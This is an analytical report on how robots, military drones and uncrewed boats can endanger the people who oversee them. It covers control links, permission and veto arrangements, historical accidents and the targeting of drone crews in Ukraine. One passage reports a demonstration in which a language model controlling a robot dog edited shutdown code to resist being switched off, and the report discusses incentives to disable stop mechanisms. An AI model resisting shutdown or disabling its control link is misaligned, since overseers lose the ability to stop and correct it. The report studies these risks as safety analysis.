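# Physical exposure of human overseers in robots and battlefield AI systems

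## The overseer as part of the machine's surroundings

Robots, armed drones and uncrewed boats mostly work under human supervision. Someone watches a screen, holds a remote control or stands near a red button, and can redirect the machine or stop it. The person, the button and the radio are all physical, so a machine strong enough to do useful work can often damage any of them it can reach. In war, an enemy can also search for the radio to find the person. Safety engineers, soldiers and AI researchers have each studied parts of this exposure, usually without much reference to one another's work.

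An *overseer* is a person who can direct, veto or stop a machine while it works. An overseer who also steers the machine or gives it tasks is an *operator*. US legislators have begun to define this power to intervene for weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a 2026 committee text would require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe way to take manual control, and enough monitoring data to use that control well.

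The *control link* is everything that carries orders and status information between overseer and machine, including the control station, antenna, relay, cable and satellite. *Reach* is the set of places and objects that the machine can physically affect through movement, contact or weapons. A factory arm bolted to the floor has a reach of a few metres, while an armed drone's reach depends on its fuel and the range of its missiles.

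A chatbot has almost no physical reach, so it cannot physically block someone from closing the program or cutting the power. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe machines that combine a robot's body with the autonomy of recent AI software. They note that purely virtual systems also misread goals and misbehave, but do not directly injure anyone. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, attribute the difference to a feedback loop in which the system senses, moves, and senses the result, so the physics of the situation can amplify an error before anyone corrects it. An image-recognition model that is harmless on a server can be hazardous when it drives motors.

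Connecting an AI model to a robot has become easier. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them a robotics expert, split into two teams to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to the AI model Claude took about half as long as the other. Once a model controls a robot, its overseer is part of the robot's surroundings. A collision sensor registers the operator as an obstacle of a certain size, just as it registers a network router.

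### A patrol robot and its operator

A four-legged robot might patrol the ground floor of an office building at night while its operator sits at a desk behind a locked glass door that the robot cannot open or break. In the corridor, a wireless router stands on a low shelf with its power cable hanging loose, and there is a red stop button on the wall further along. The router carries the operator's orders, the robot's camera feed and the button's stop signal.

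| Item | Within the robot's reach? | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Not at the desk; yes in the corridor | Nobody watches the picture or sends orders |
| Desk console | No | The operator can neither see nor steer, but can walk to the button |
| Router | Yes: the robot can hit the shelf or snag the cable | Orders, picture and stop signal all disappear together |
| Wall button | Yes: the robot can break it or stand in front of it | The operator can still stop the robot from the desk |
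| Stop circuit inside the robot | Yes: the robot carries it | Neither desk nor button can halt the motors |

A router failure disables both of the building's seemingly independent ways to stop the robot. How much that matters depends on the signal. If the button sends a message only when someone presses it, then after the router fails the button looks the same as before but does nothing. If the robot needs a steady all-clear message to keep moving, the same failure halts it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a machinery law that applies from 20 January 2027, takes the second approach by requiring remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time.

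The operator is out of the robot's reach at the desk, but when the console freezes, the operator has to enter a corridor with a robot that may be misbehaving to get to the button. The regulation requires designers to put controls outside the *danger zone*, which is any zone in or around a machine where a person's health or safety is at risk, but it allows exceptions where necessary for devices such as emergency stops. Anyone wholly or partly inside the zone is an *exposed person*, so the operator becomes one by going to fix the problem. Reach is a broader notion than danger zone because it covers objects as well as people. For example, the router is within reach all night, whether or not anyone is near it.

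### Four routes to harm

Overseers can be harmed by a fault or unintended command, misidentification, enemy action, or incentives. Cases are easiest to sort by which of these started them.

The simplest accidents come from faults or operator error. A motor controller can fail and make the patrol robot lurch, or the operator can type the wrong room number and send it through a doorway where a colleague is standing. Perlo and colleagues also list badly specified goals and poor understanding of a situation among the causes of accidental injury, so a robot can hurt someone even when its hardware is working properly.

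When a machine misidentifies someone, it does what its designers intended, but to the wrong person. A patrol robot might mistake its own operator, walking around at night, for an intruder and block the stairs. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trace in *Safety in Embodied AI* how a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, unsafe plans and dangerous actions. In weapons systems, the result is friendly fire. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense on 12 June to ask how a revised Pentagon policy would prevent friendly fire against American troops, including incidents that begin with a targeting recommendation from AI software.

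Enemy action covers anything an opponent does to use the machine or its link against the people who run it. An intruder might take over the patrol robot or feed it false sensor readings. On a battlefield, the enemy may locate the operator's transmitter and shell it, which endangers the operator without the machine doing anything.

These routes overlap in practice. Feng and colleagues describe the traditional split between *safety*, which deals with random faults, and *security*, which deals with deliberate attack, and then give an example that doesn't fit it. A laser pulse from an attacker and an unlucky reflection can produce the same error in a robot's laser-ranging sensor. Gallego's letter raises a military version of the problem. Because the United States could lose access to bases abroad after a friendly-fire incident, an adversary has a reason to manipulate a weapon into causing one.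 That would be enemy action carried out through misidentification, and an investigator who looked only at the weapon's last decision would miss the manipulation.

Harm through incentive requires a system that chooses actions by their expected results. If the overseer's next order would make such a system less successful at its goal, the system could do better by preventing the order. It could then harm the overseer without any fault, mistake or enemy involved, as in a much-repeated 2023 story about a US Air Force drone. The evidence for this route is thinner than for the others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical paper, accepts that there is evidence that some current AI systems resist shutdown in some situations, but questions how far that evidence supports the claim that future systems will do so when their acts would lead to existential catastrophe. The claim that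 a system would injure a person to avoid an order is different from both and would need its own evidence.

Official policy deals mostly with the other routes. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, lists causes of failure that include human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyberattack, jamming, spoofing and decoys. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch quotes the list in its review of the 2023 version. No entry specifically covers a system that gains by removing its operator, although "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" could be read broadly enough to include one.

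The directive is mainly concerned with *unintended engagements*. The 2012 version defined these as uses of force that damaged persons or objects the operators had not meant to target. The 2023 version defines them as uses of force *against* persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Human Rights Watch reads the new wording as narrower, since it may exclude unintended harm from a strike on the right target, but a Pentagon official told the group that the aim was to broaden the term. If Human Rights Watch is right, the definition no longer covers an operator hit by fragments from a correctly aimed strike.

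### What the action is for

An *overseer-directed action* is an action by the machine whose function is to harm, obstruct or remove the overseer. A *link-directed action* is one whose function is to cut, avoid or disable the control link or the stop mechanism. When the injury or the broken link is only a by-product, it is an accident, however bad the outcome. (None of this requires the machine to have feelings about its operator.)

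One way to tell an accident from a link-directed action is to ask whether the machine would have done the same thing if it had not affected the link. Suppose the patrol robot knocks the router off its shelf. If the robot cuts that corner every night and would have passed just as close to an empty shelf, this was an accident. The action is link-directed if the robot normally passes at a safe distance but leaves its usual path to hit the shelf when the operator is about to call it back. A single fall will rarely settle the question, so someone would have to run the patrol again with the router unplugged, or moved to another shelf, and see what the robot does.

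Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a demonstration much like this example. A language model controlled a robot dog whose task was to patrol a room with a big red shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. The action Palisade names is changing the shutdown-related code, which is link-directed because it disabled the stop mechanism and left the person alone. The model did not use the dog's legs to do this, and a program with the same file access but no body could have made the same edit. The demonstration is good evidence that link-directed action can occur on a real robot, but little evidence about whether a robot would use its physical reach to prevent a shutdown.

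An attacker can also supply the purpose of a robot's action. Perlo and colleagues cite research on *jailbreaking*, which means tricking an AI model past its safety rules, and warn that it could let someone deliberately make a robot collide with people. If an attacker hijacks a patrol robot and makes it charge its operator, the action is overseer-directed, but it results from enemy action. The term "incentive" applies only when the reason for an action lies in the system's own objective.

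### Who counts as an overseer

The definitions are harder to apply when the person in command is not the person in danger. A drone pilot on another continent is an overseer far outside the aircraft's reach, while the launch crew stands next to the propeller. A crew member who can abort the takeoff is also an overseer until the aircraft leaves, after which only the pilot can stop it. If nobody in the crew can abort, they are exposed without being overseers, and their safety depends on someone who may see them only through a camera. The aircraft can also reach part of the control link, such as an antenna beside the runway, even when the pilot's console is out of reach.

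A safety driver in a self-driving car is an overseer because they can brake or take the wheel. They are always within the machine's reach, so they lack the distance that protects a drone pilot. The most important parts of their link to the car are the brake pedal and the steering column. Link-directed action could mean software ignoring the brake pedal, rather than a robot knocking over a router, and the car would not need to touch anyone.

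A crew towing an uncrewed boat is exposed to the machine through the tow rope. If the uncrewed boat's engine starts at the wrong moment, it can drag or capsize the towing boat, as in an accident in June 2025. The crew are overseers only if they have a working stop control on board. If they have only a voice radio to an operator elsewhere, they can ask for a stop but must wait for the operator to act.

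The oddest case is a bystander, such as a cleaner who happens to be within arm's length of the patrol robot's wall button. The cleaner can stop the robot, and is therefore an overseer while within reach, with no training and perhaps no idea what the button does. European Union law uses different categories to assign duties. Its *supervisor* is a person responsible for supervising an autonomous mobile machine, which excludes the cleaner. Its *operator* includes people who install, clean or repair the machine, whether or not they could stop it in motion. For physical exposure, the ability to stop the machine is the better test, because an incentive to prevent a stop would apply to anyone who can cause one, whatever their job. The regulation also excludes aircraft, ordinary road vehicles, seagoing vessels and military machinery, so it is relevant to the drone, the car and the boat only by analogy.

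### Permission and veto

Military writers classify weapons by the human's place in a decision "loop". *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) defines a *human-in-the-loop* weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force only with a human command, and a *human-on-the-loop* weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and human-supervised weapons. A weapon that selects and engages targets with no further human intervention is "out of the loop", or fully autonomous.

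For the overseer's own safety, it is more useful to ask what the machine does when the overseer is silent. Under a *permission arrangement*, roughly what is meant by "in the loop", the machine may act only after the overseer says yes. Under a *veto arrangement*, roughly "on the loop", it may act unless the overseer says no. An unconscious operator, a cut cable and a jammed radio all produce silence, which leaves the weapon waiting under permission but lets it carry on under a veto, with nobody able to call it off. A system that gained by acting would therefore gain from its overseer's silence only under a veto, because under permission it would still need a yes, real or forged.

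The match is rough partly because of timing. The Congressional Research Service counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a human picked the target, but after launch that permission stands whatever happens to the person who gave it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case from June 2025, when Ukrainian operators selected targets on Russian airfields for drones that could adjust their flight and strike even after losing the radio signal. The labels also cover only the choice of targets, not ordinary movement. An armed ground robot might need permission for every shot but drive on its own unless someone stops it, which could endanger a soldier standing behind it.

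The hardware also doesn't determine which arrangement applies. Just Security's other example is the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can run a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage. A drone built to let its operator veto an attack was reportedly being used in a way that required the operator's permission, and a change of orders could presumably reverse that without any change to the aircraft.

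The two arrangements can also be combined. Under the European Union's regulation, the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine can remotely stop it, start it or send it to a safe position, but does not have to approve each movement. This gives the supervisor a veto, but the machine must also be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. It can therefore keep working if the supervisor does nothing, but not if the connection is lost. The law defines the supervisory function as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device, so a patrol robot could arguably meet the requirement while its console is switched on and its operator is out of the room.

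## Incidents in which machines endangered their own operators

Faults and stray commands started nearly all the well-documented accidents in which a machine hurt or nearly hurt its operators. The machines range from a 1944 torpedo to a 2025 drone boat, and few had intelligent software. In most cases someone was close by when the machine moved, often to fix something that had already gone wrong.

### Two drone-boat accidents off California

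On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing several of the US Navy's uncrewed boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a test. At about 3:28 p.m., the engine of one uncrewed boat started while the boat was still on the tow rope. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* blamed "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The captain declined medical attention, and the test team stopped work for a safety stand-down. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction.

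The journalist Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in her book *Project Maven* (2026), and Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the passage. The boat was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, a 16-foot vessel from BlackSea Technologies. The Navy was mainly testing autonomy software from two suppliers, L3Harris and Anduril. The engines were supposed to stay in neutral during the tow, and a safety lock was supposed to keep the boats out of autonomous mode until they were well out to sea. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released the lock on a boat running L3Harris's software. Autonomous mode came on, which required the boat to stay 80 metres away from every other object.

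The GARC was on a tow rope, so the towboat was presumably much closer than 80 metres, and driving away from it only pulled the rope tight. The GARC sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side across the towboat's path until the towboat capsized. The GARC then turned round and sped back towards it. The captain of another towboat drove between them, and a third boat picked up the person in the water. This all took about three minutes.

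Manson writes that the reasons for the final turn are still unclear. There is little evidence that the boat was targeting an overseer, though it might look that way on video. The captain could not take control of the GARC, and the operator who could send it commands stood safely on the dock, so even a scheming machine would have gained nothing by getting rid of the captain. The rope is a likelier cause, since a boat pulling hard against a tether tends to swing in an arc, and a long enough arc brings it back to where it started. That is a guess, though, and the 80-metre rule alone cannot explain the turn because the boat was closing the distance.

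The published explanations are not fully consistent. The Navy described a command that turned the engine on, while Manson described a message that released a lock. Releasing a lock should not start anything, so either the message did more than it should have or something else switched the boat into autonomous mode. In August 2025, Reuters cited one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the matter who said that software failures had combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. L3Harris defended its software and said that the dock operator was not its employee.

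Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. Both changes make sense whichever explanation is correct. The button should stop a mistyped message from the dock from activating a boat, and the display gives a towboat captain a better chance of noticing that the boat in tow is no longer passive.

Some weeks later, in July, a different uncrewed boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second uncrewed boat hit the stalled one on its starboard side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the moving boat as a GARC and the stalled one as a Corsair, made by Saronic. In the footage, the GARC hits a wave, rises out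 of the water and rides over the Corsair's foredeck, apparently without stopping.

Neither Reuters nor The Maritime Executive mentions any injuries or anyone on board. The accident still bears on the safety of overseers because people approach a stalled machine to fix it. If a technician had been leaning over the Corsair's foredeck to restart it, the GARC would have hit the technician. Reuters' source attributed this accident to the same mixture of software failure and human error, and the Pentagon unit that had bought the technology indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

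The boats have since been armed. At the time of the capsizing, according to Manson, the people behind the Pentagon's drone programme were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. Thirteen months later, the GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). By then, US forces had used three Corsairs to attack a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran (Barrett, 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). A repeat of the June accident with an armed boat would be much more dangerous for the towboat.

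In an earlier accident, a Navy drone flew into a warship during training at sea. It breached the hull, caused about $30 million of damage and left sailors with minor injuries. According to Claims Journal's *Human Error Partly to Blame for Naval Drone Crash* (2014), the Navy's report found that the control tower at Point Mugu naval base had been slow to react. The Navy took administrative action against the ship's commander and three crew members. As in the harbour, some of the people responsible for stopping the machine were safely ashore when it hit others.

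### Weapons that struck their own side

The US submarine *Tang* sank in the Formosa Strait on the night of 24 October 1944 after her own torpedo hit her. The torpedo broke the surface, curved to the left and kept turning. *Tang*'s crew tried to steer out of its circle, but it struck near the after torpedo room about 20 seconds after launch. Seventy-eight people died. Nine, including the commander, survived and became prisoners of the Japanese. The torpedo was the last of 24 that *Tang* fired on the patrol, according to the memorial site On Eternal Patrol.

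A torpedo in the Second World War often had to turn after leaving the tube. A gyroscope steered it onto the chosen bearing, and it was then meant to run straight to the target. If it kept turning, it circled back toward the submarine. Amusing Planet (2019) counts at least thirty documented circular runs by American torpedoes during the war. Two of them sank the submarines that had fired them, *Tang* in 1944 and *Tullibee* earlier that year. *Tullibee* had a single survivor.

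That suggests submarines survived about fourteen in fifteen circular runs, but the true rate was probably lower. Investigators knew what happened to *Tullibee* because a lone survivor described it. A submarine that sank with everyone aboard after a circular run would most likely have been recorded as lost to enemy action or unknown causes.

The crew could not call off the torpedo after launch, so they could only move out of its way.

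Acoustic torpedoes created a different danger. The German T-5 steered towards sound, and the submarine that launched it was also making noise. U-boat command twice told its captains to dive deep after firing one, in case it came back. A T-5 that homed in on its own submarine could be working as designed, so this was a problem of misidentification, which a procedure could reduce even without better hardware. (Later torpedoes carry devices that shut them down if they turn back.)

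The worst of these accidents on land was on 12 October 2007 at Lohatla, a South African army training ground. Nine soldiers died and fifteen were injured when a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired along a line of other guns. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports the account that the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave to parliament four days later. Eight guns, each with a crew of four, stood 20 metres apart and were shooting at ground targets up to two kilometres away. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working. Technicians repaired it while the others continued firing, and straight after the repair it swung fully to the left and fired a burst.

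The gun's shells hit crews at the guns to its left, so most of the victims were overseeing identical weapons and had no control over the one that killed them. According to Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), an officer tried to stop the gun but failed.

Even the length of the burst is uncertain. According to the earliest newspaper account, the gun fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. Lekota told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second, but that is at least 120 shots a second, which is hard to believe for a cannon this size. By January the reported figure was eight shells in two seconds, a far more plausible rate.

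Lekota told parliament that all eight guns had been in manual mode that day, in which the crew points the gun at the target and clamps the barrel in place. Computerised safety boundaries apply only in electric mode, when the barrels are free to move. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) listed a software glitch among the first theories, because the gun could aim under computer control. Some discussions of autonomous weapons still describe the accident as a robot killing its own side.

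A military board of inquiry reported in January 2008 that the cause was mechanical. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) describes how a part linking the hand-drive selector to the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. The board's engineers also learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The army checked its 48 guns and found sheared pins in ten. It took the guns out of service, and the board recommended inspections, a safer redesign, new acceptance tests and training without live ammunition.

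The board and the police each ruled out software and human negligence. Richard Young, a defence IT expert, disagreed about negligence. He told Engelbrecht (2008, *Software acquitted*) that the gun's end-stops, physical blocks that keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc, seemed to have been missing. He said they would also have disconnected the gun's electrical and hydraulic systems.

Young and the board could both be right. The gun could have swung round because the part broke, and kept turning because it had no end-stops. If the crew had just resumed shooting when the mount gave way, that may be enough to explain the firing. Sheared pins in ten of 48 guns strongly support the mechanical finding, since they show that the weakness was common. The evidence for the missing end-stops is one outside expert's reading of the information available at the time. If Young was right, though, the army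 could have prevented the deaths without knowing about the pins.

### Deaths and injuries around industrial robots

Robert Williams, aged 25, died on 25 January 1979 at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where a one-ton robot that retrieved parts from storage racks had started to run slowly. According to Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*, Williams reportedly climbed into a rack to fetch parts by hand, and the robot's arm struck him in the head. The robot went on working, and nobody found his body for half an hour. A jury later ordered the manufacturer to pay his family $10 million. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the family complained that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise.

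Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Japan, died in July 1981. By the usual account, he entered a robot's enclosure to attend to the robot without fully shutting it down, and its arm pushed him into a neighbouring machine. Williams, too, had gone in because of a robot, in his case a slow one. Neither robot could tell a person from the metal parts it normally handled.

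Investigators left a much more detailed record of a death in Michigan three years later. On 21 July 1984, a 34-year-old operator of a die-casting system, which forms parts from molten metal, was found pinned between the back of a robot and a steel pole. The robot had stalled while pressing on the operator's chest, and the operator died five days later. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) reports what a team from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health learned at the plant. The operator had 15 years' experience in die casting and had finished a one-week robotics course about a month before. Colleagues considered the operator highly skilled, but they had seen the operator inside the robot's working area while it was running and had warned against it.

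A safety rail ran along two sides of that area, with a gate wired to an electrical interlock. The operator had probably gone over, under or around the rail, perhaps to clear scrap metal from the floor. The pole was a safety device meant to restrict unwanted movements of the arm, but it also created a place where the robot could crush someone, which nobody at the plant seems to have recognised. Workers tended to watch the arm rather than the back of the robot, which was the part that injured the operator. The company later replaced the rail with a chain-link fence.

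The pole and the GARC's 80-metre rule were both sensible precautions for normal operation, but each became dangerous once a person or a boat was somewhere the designers had not planned for.

NIOSH described the 1984 death as the first documented robot fatality in the United States, although Williams had died in the same state five years earlier. Such deaths are still difficult to count. For *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the written descriptions in a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Of the 41, 34 involved stationary robots, and 32 occurred when a robot struck the person while moving under its own power.

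At least 24 of the 41 people died while someone was doing maintenance on the robot. The descriptions give the type of work in 17 of those cases, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that. Some of the increase is probably due to the census allowing longer descriptions from 2011. In older surveys of non-fatal injuries in Japan and Sweden, which CDC cites, the largest share likewise happened during programming or repair.

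Layne also describes several closely investigated cases. One worker climbed on top of a robot to look for tools, and the moulding machine started its next cycle. Another was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated. A third was struck by a robotic platform after somebody accidentally tripped a light sensor. All three machines still had power and were waiting for a signal, a state that can look much like being switched off. For traditional industrial robots, Layne recommends guarded enclosures, complete shutdown and *lockout*, in which workers cut the power and lock the switch so that nobody can restore it while they are inside.

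The count of 41 deaths is probably too low. Layne believes the keyword search missed cases, and there is no agreed definition of a robot to search for. According to EHS Today, NIOSH researchers had earlier counted at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, which is 20 more in a shorter period. The counts presumably differ because they used different criteria for what was robot-related. Both average only two or three deaths a year nationwide. Neither count measures how dangerous it is to supervise a robot, because nobody has matched the deaths to the hours people spent near the machines.

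Injuries are far more common than deaths. The largest collection is in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which found 1,076 claims in that one state over twenty years. About 85% were minor, needing only medical care or up to seven days off work. But about a fifth of all claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and at least 202 involved a robot with its power off. Many of these workers would have had the same injury next to any heavy machine.

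In one of the Ohio cases, a worker reached underneath an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over the worker's hand. Overseers face the same problem when they have to get close to a machine to use its safety controls, as with the patrol robot's stop button on the corridor wall.

Robot claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have helped, but they lacked reliable employee numbers for every firm and so could not calculate injury rates. Their data also exclude most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and workers who never filed a claim because they feared retaliation or did not understand the system. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied federal reports of 77 severe injuries from 2015 to 2022 and concluded that the written descriptions needed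 more structure and detail. Without that detail, readers often cannot tell whether the injured person could have stopped the robot.

### Humanoid robots and missing reports

These counts end in 2017, 2020 and 2022, before companies began using humanoid robots in any numbers. Public impressions of their dangers come mostly from videos. In a clip that spread widely in May 2025, a humanoid hanging from a small crane suddenly thrashes its arms and legs with people standing nearby. Viewers cannot tell whether the cause was a wrong command, a broken sensor or a balance program reacting to the lack of a floor under the robot's feet, each of which would need a different remedy.

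Reuters took several steps to verify footage of the July 2025 boat collision. It confirmed the footage with two sources, matched the landscape, and compared the boat's structure and its name, GARC-096, with earlier pictures. These checks established the type of boat and the location, but the explanation for the crash had to come from a person who knew about the test. Evidence for the 1984 death in Michigan came from a medical examiner, a site visit and interviews with co-workers. A video of a humanoid robot with no such corroboration is at best a record of a near miss and should not be counted with these incidents.

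Military accidents are easy to miss as well. All 41 deaths in Layne's study were in private industry. The July collision became public only because Reuters obtained the videos, and the Navy declined to comment on it. The June capsizing was in the news within about a week, but its entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026), dates from 29 June 2026, a year after the event, and lists a single news report. Accidents that nobody filmed or leaked may be missing altogether, and near misses are even less likely to become public than injuries.

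Better reporting would improve the figures for faults and stray commands, but it would not reveal much about incentives. A torpedo with a jammed rudder and a gun with a broken pin have no representation of the people who command them. Neither do most factory robots, which are unaware of their surroundings, as Murashov et al. point out. Such machines could not have hurt someone in order to avoid an order, so the absence of any such case in decades of accidents is no reassurance about machines that can plan. The GARC came closest to having the necessary abilities, since its software tracked nearby objects and moved in response to them, but it was designed to avoid all objects alike and treated a towboat with a captain aboard the same as a buoy.

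## The control link as a target and as a clue to the operator's position

An enemy can harm a machine's overseers without going near the machine, because the radio signals that carry their orders can reveal where they are. In Ukraine, both armies have formed units to find and kill drone crews. The crews have changed where they sit and how they work, and some drones now fly with no link to a crew.

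### The parts of the link and the people near them

Much of the fighting involves *first-person-view* (FPV) drones, small aircraft whose pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. The pilot's hand controller connects to a radio transmitter and an antenna, often on a mast or a roof. The drone carries a receiver for commands and a transmitter for video. If hills or distance block the signal, the crew can place a *relay*, a device that retransmits the signal, on high ground or aboard a second drone. Many crews also have a satellite terminal that connects them to their headquarters.

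The goggles and controller are always within arm's length of the pilot. The antenna may be a few metres away or, with enough cable, much further. Nobody needs to stand beside a relay except to install or repair it, and the drone is near its crew only at takeoff and landing.

*Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a study for a British defence think tank, found that FPV pilots have to stay still while they fly and need a connection with very little delay. Teams that fly reconnaissance drones have up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment, so they cannot leave quickly if they suspect the enemy has found them.

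An enemy can locate a radio transmitter because its signal spreads. A signal strong enough to reach a drone several kilometres away also travels past the drone and off to the sides, where other receivers can pick it up. One receiver can estimate the signal's direction, and several in different places can estimate the position of its source. Encryption does not prevent this, because it hides a message's content but leaves the transmission detectable. Narrow beams and short transmissions make a crew harder to find, but a pilot steering by hand has to transmit almost continuously.

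The video signal comes from the drone, so tracing it leads to the aircraft rather than the crew. But an enemy can also intercept the video and watch it. Watling describes forces doing this to learn what the other side is targeting. If the camera is on during takeoff or landing, the video could also show the crew's surroundings.

A drone's flight path can expose its crew even when nobody intercepts the control signal. Someone has to fit the battery and explosive by hand, so a drone usually takes off close to its crew. A reusable drone also returns, and each landing gives observers another chance to locate the crew. One-way attack drones don't return, but launching them repeatedly from the same place creates much the same risk.

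### How drone crews became priority targets

Russia's best-known unit for hunting drone crews is Rubicon, which the Russian defence ministry created in August 2024. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) reports that the unit grew from 1,450 people in 2025 to about 5,000 by 2026, and that this rapid growth lowered the quality of its recruits. Rubicon uses radio reconnaissance to find drones and their operators, as RFE/RL reports, and each of its teams specialises in one kind of Ukrainian drone. Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian operator as saying that pilots are targeted because they are harder to replace than drones.

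Rubicon also attacks the rest of the link. The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* describes strikes on antennas and Starlink satellite terminals, which keep Ukrainian crews connected and probably cost less than the drones that destroy them. The newspaper also counted Rubicon's published strike videos: 31 in January 2025, 1,016 in June and 2,246 in November. It could not verify each strike, and the videos cover targets of every kind. They show that the unit was growing fast and publicising its work, but they are weak evidence of how many pilots it killed.

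Ukraine does the same to Russian crews. "They are hunting us; we are hunting them," a Ukrainian drone soldier says in RFE/RL's *Drone Attacks Even The Odds For Ukrainian Frontline Units*. After Robert Brovdi took command of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, he made drone operators his main target, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just declared open season on Russia’s drone nests*. Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed hits and can exchange the points for drones and other equipment. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* reports that an operator is now worth twice as many points as an infantry soldier.

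Brovdi said Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces struck 1,012 Russian launch sites in January 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia sets another anti-record for wartime losses* (2026). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Ukrainian operators hit nearly 10,000 Russian drone-operator positions in May, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone output grew 12.7% month-on-month* (2026). For July, the SSU, Ukraine's security service, claimed 549 drone crews and 2,182 antennas and communications nodes for its Alfa unit alone.

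Brovdi counted the launch sites hit by one branch, while Syrskyi counted operator positions hit by Ukrainian operators in general, so the difference between January and May does not show a tenfold increase. The 10,000 positions also cannot mean 10,000 dead crews. Syrskyi said in the same briefing that Russia had recruited only 14,500 contract personnel into its unmanned units since the start of the year. Although many Russian drone operators serve in ordinary units, losses on that scale would have emptied the drone force within months. Some of the positions were presumably empty, and Ukrainian forces may have hit others more than once. For comparison, Watling reports that Ukrainian analysts estimate drones destroyed about half as many Russian artillery pieces as publicly claimed, mainly because crews recover and repair damaged guns.

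The only casualty rate for a particular formation comes from Euromaidan Press' *The most dangerous drone unit Russia has just lost its logistics base* (2026), which mentions that one Ukrainian brigade reportedly lost 70% of its drone operators to Rubicon in a single week. The article doesn't name the brigade or give a source for the figure. The figure may be accurate for one very bad week, but it should not be treated as typical. Neither army publishes its losses among drone crews, so outsiders can't calculate how dangerous the job is compared with, say, serving in the infantry.

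The effect on how crews work is better documented. Watling found that Russia's systematic attacks aim to push Ukrainian crews away from the front, which shortens the distance their drones can fly into Russian-held territory. Most FPV kills now happen within three kilometres either side of the foremost Ukrainian positions. Crews that remain nearer the front camouflage themselves, change their launch sites and avoid unnecessary movement, according to prm.ua's *The superiority of Ukrainian drones is under threat*, which summarises Financial Times reporting.

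A crew that stays in one place gives the enemy more time to find it, but moving means carrying heavy equipment along roads the enemy watches. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russian drones that, in early 2026, lay beside supply routes and took off when a target approached. Digging in helps protect a crew while it stays put. Watling lists dug-in pilots among the targets that most drones cannot reliably destroy, though heavier weapons can.

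### Weapons that home on radio signals

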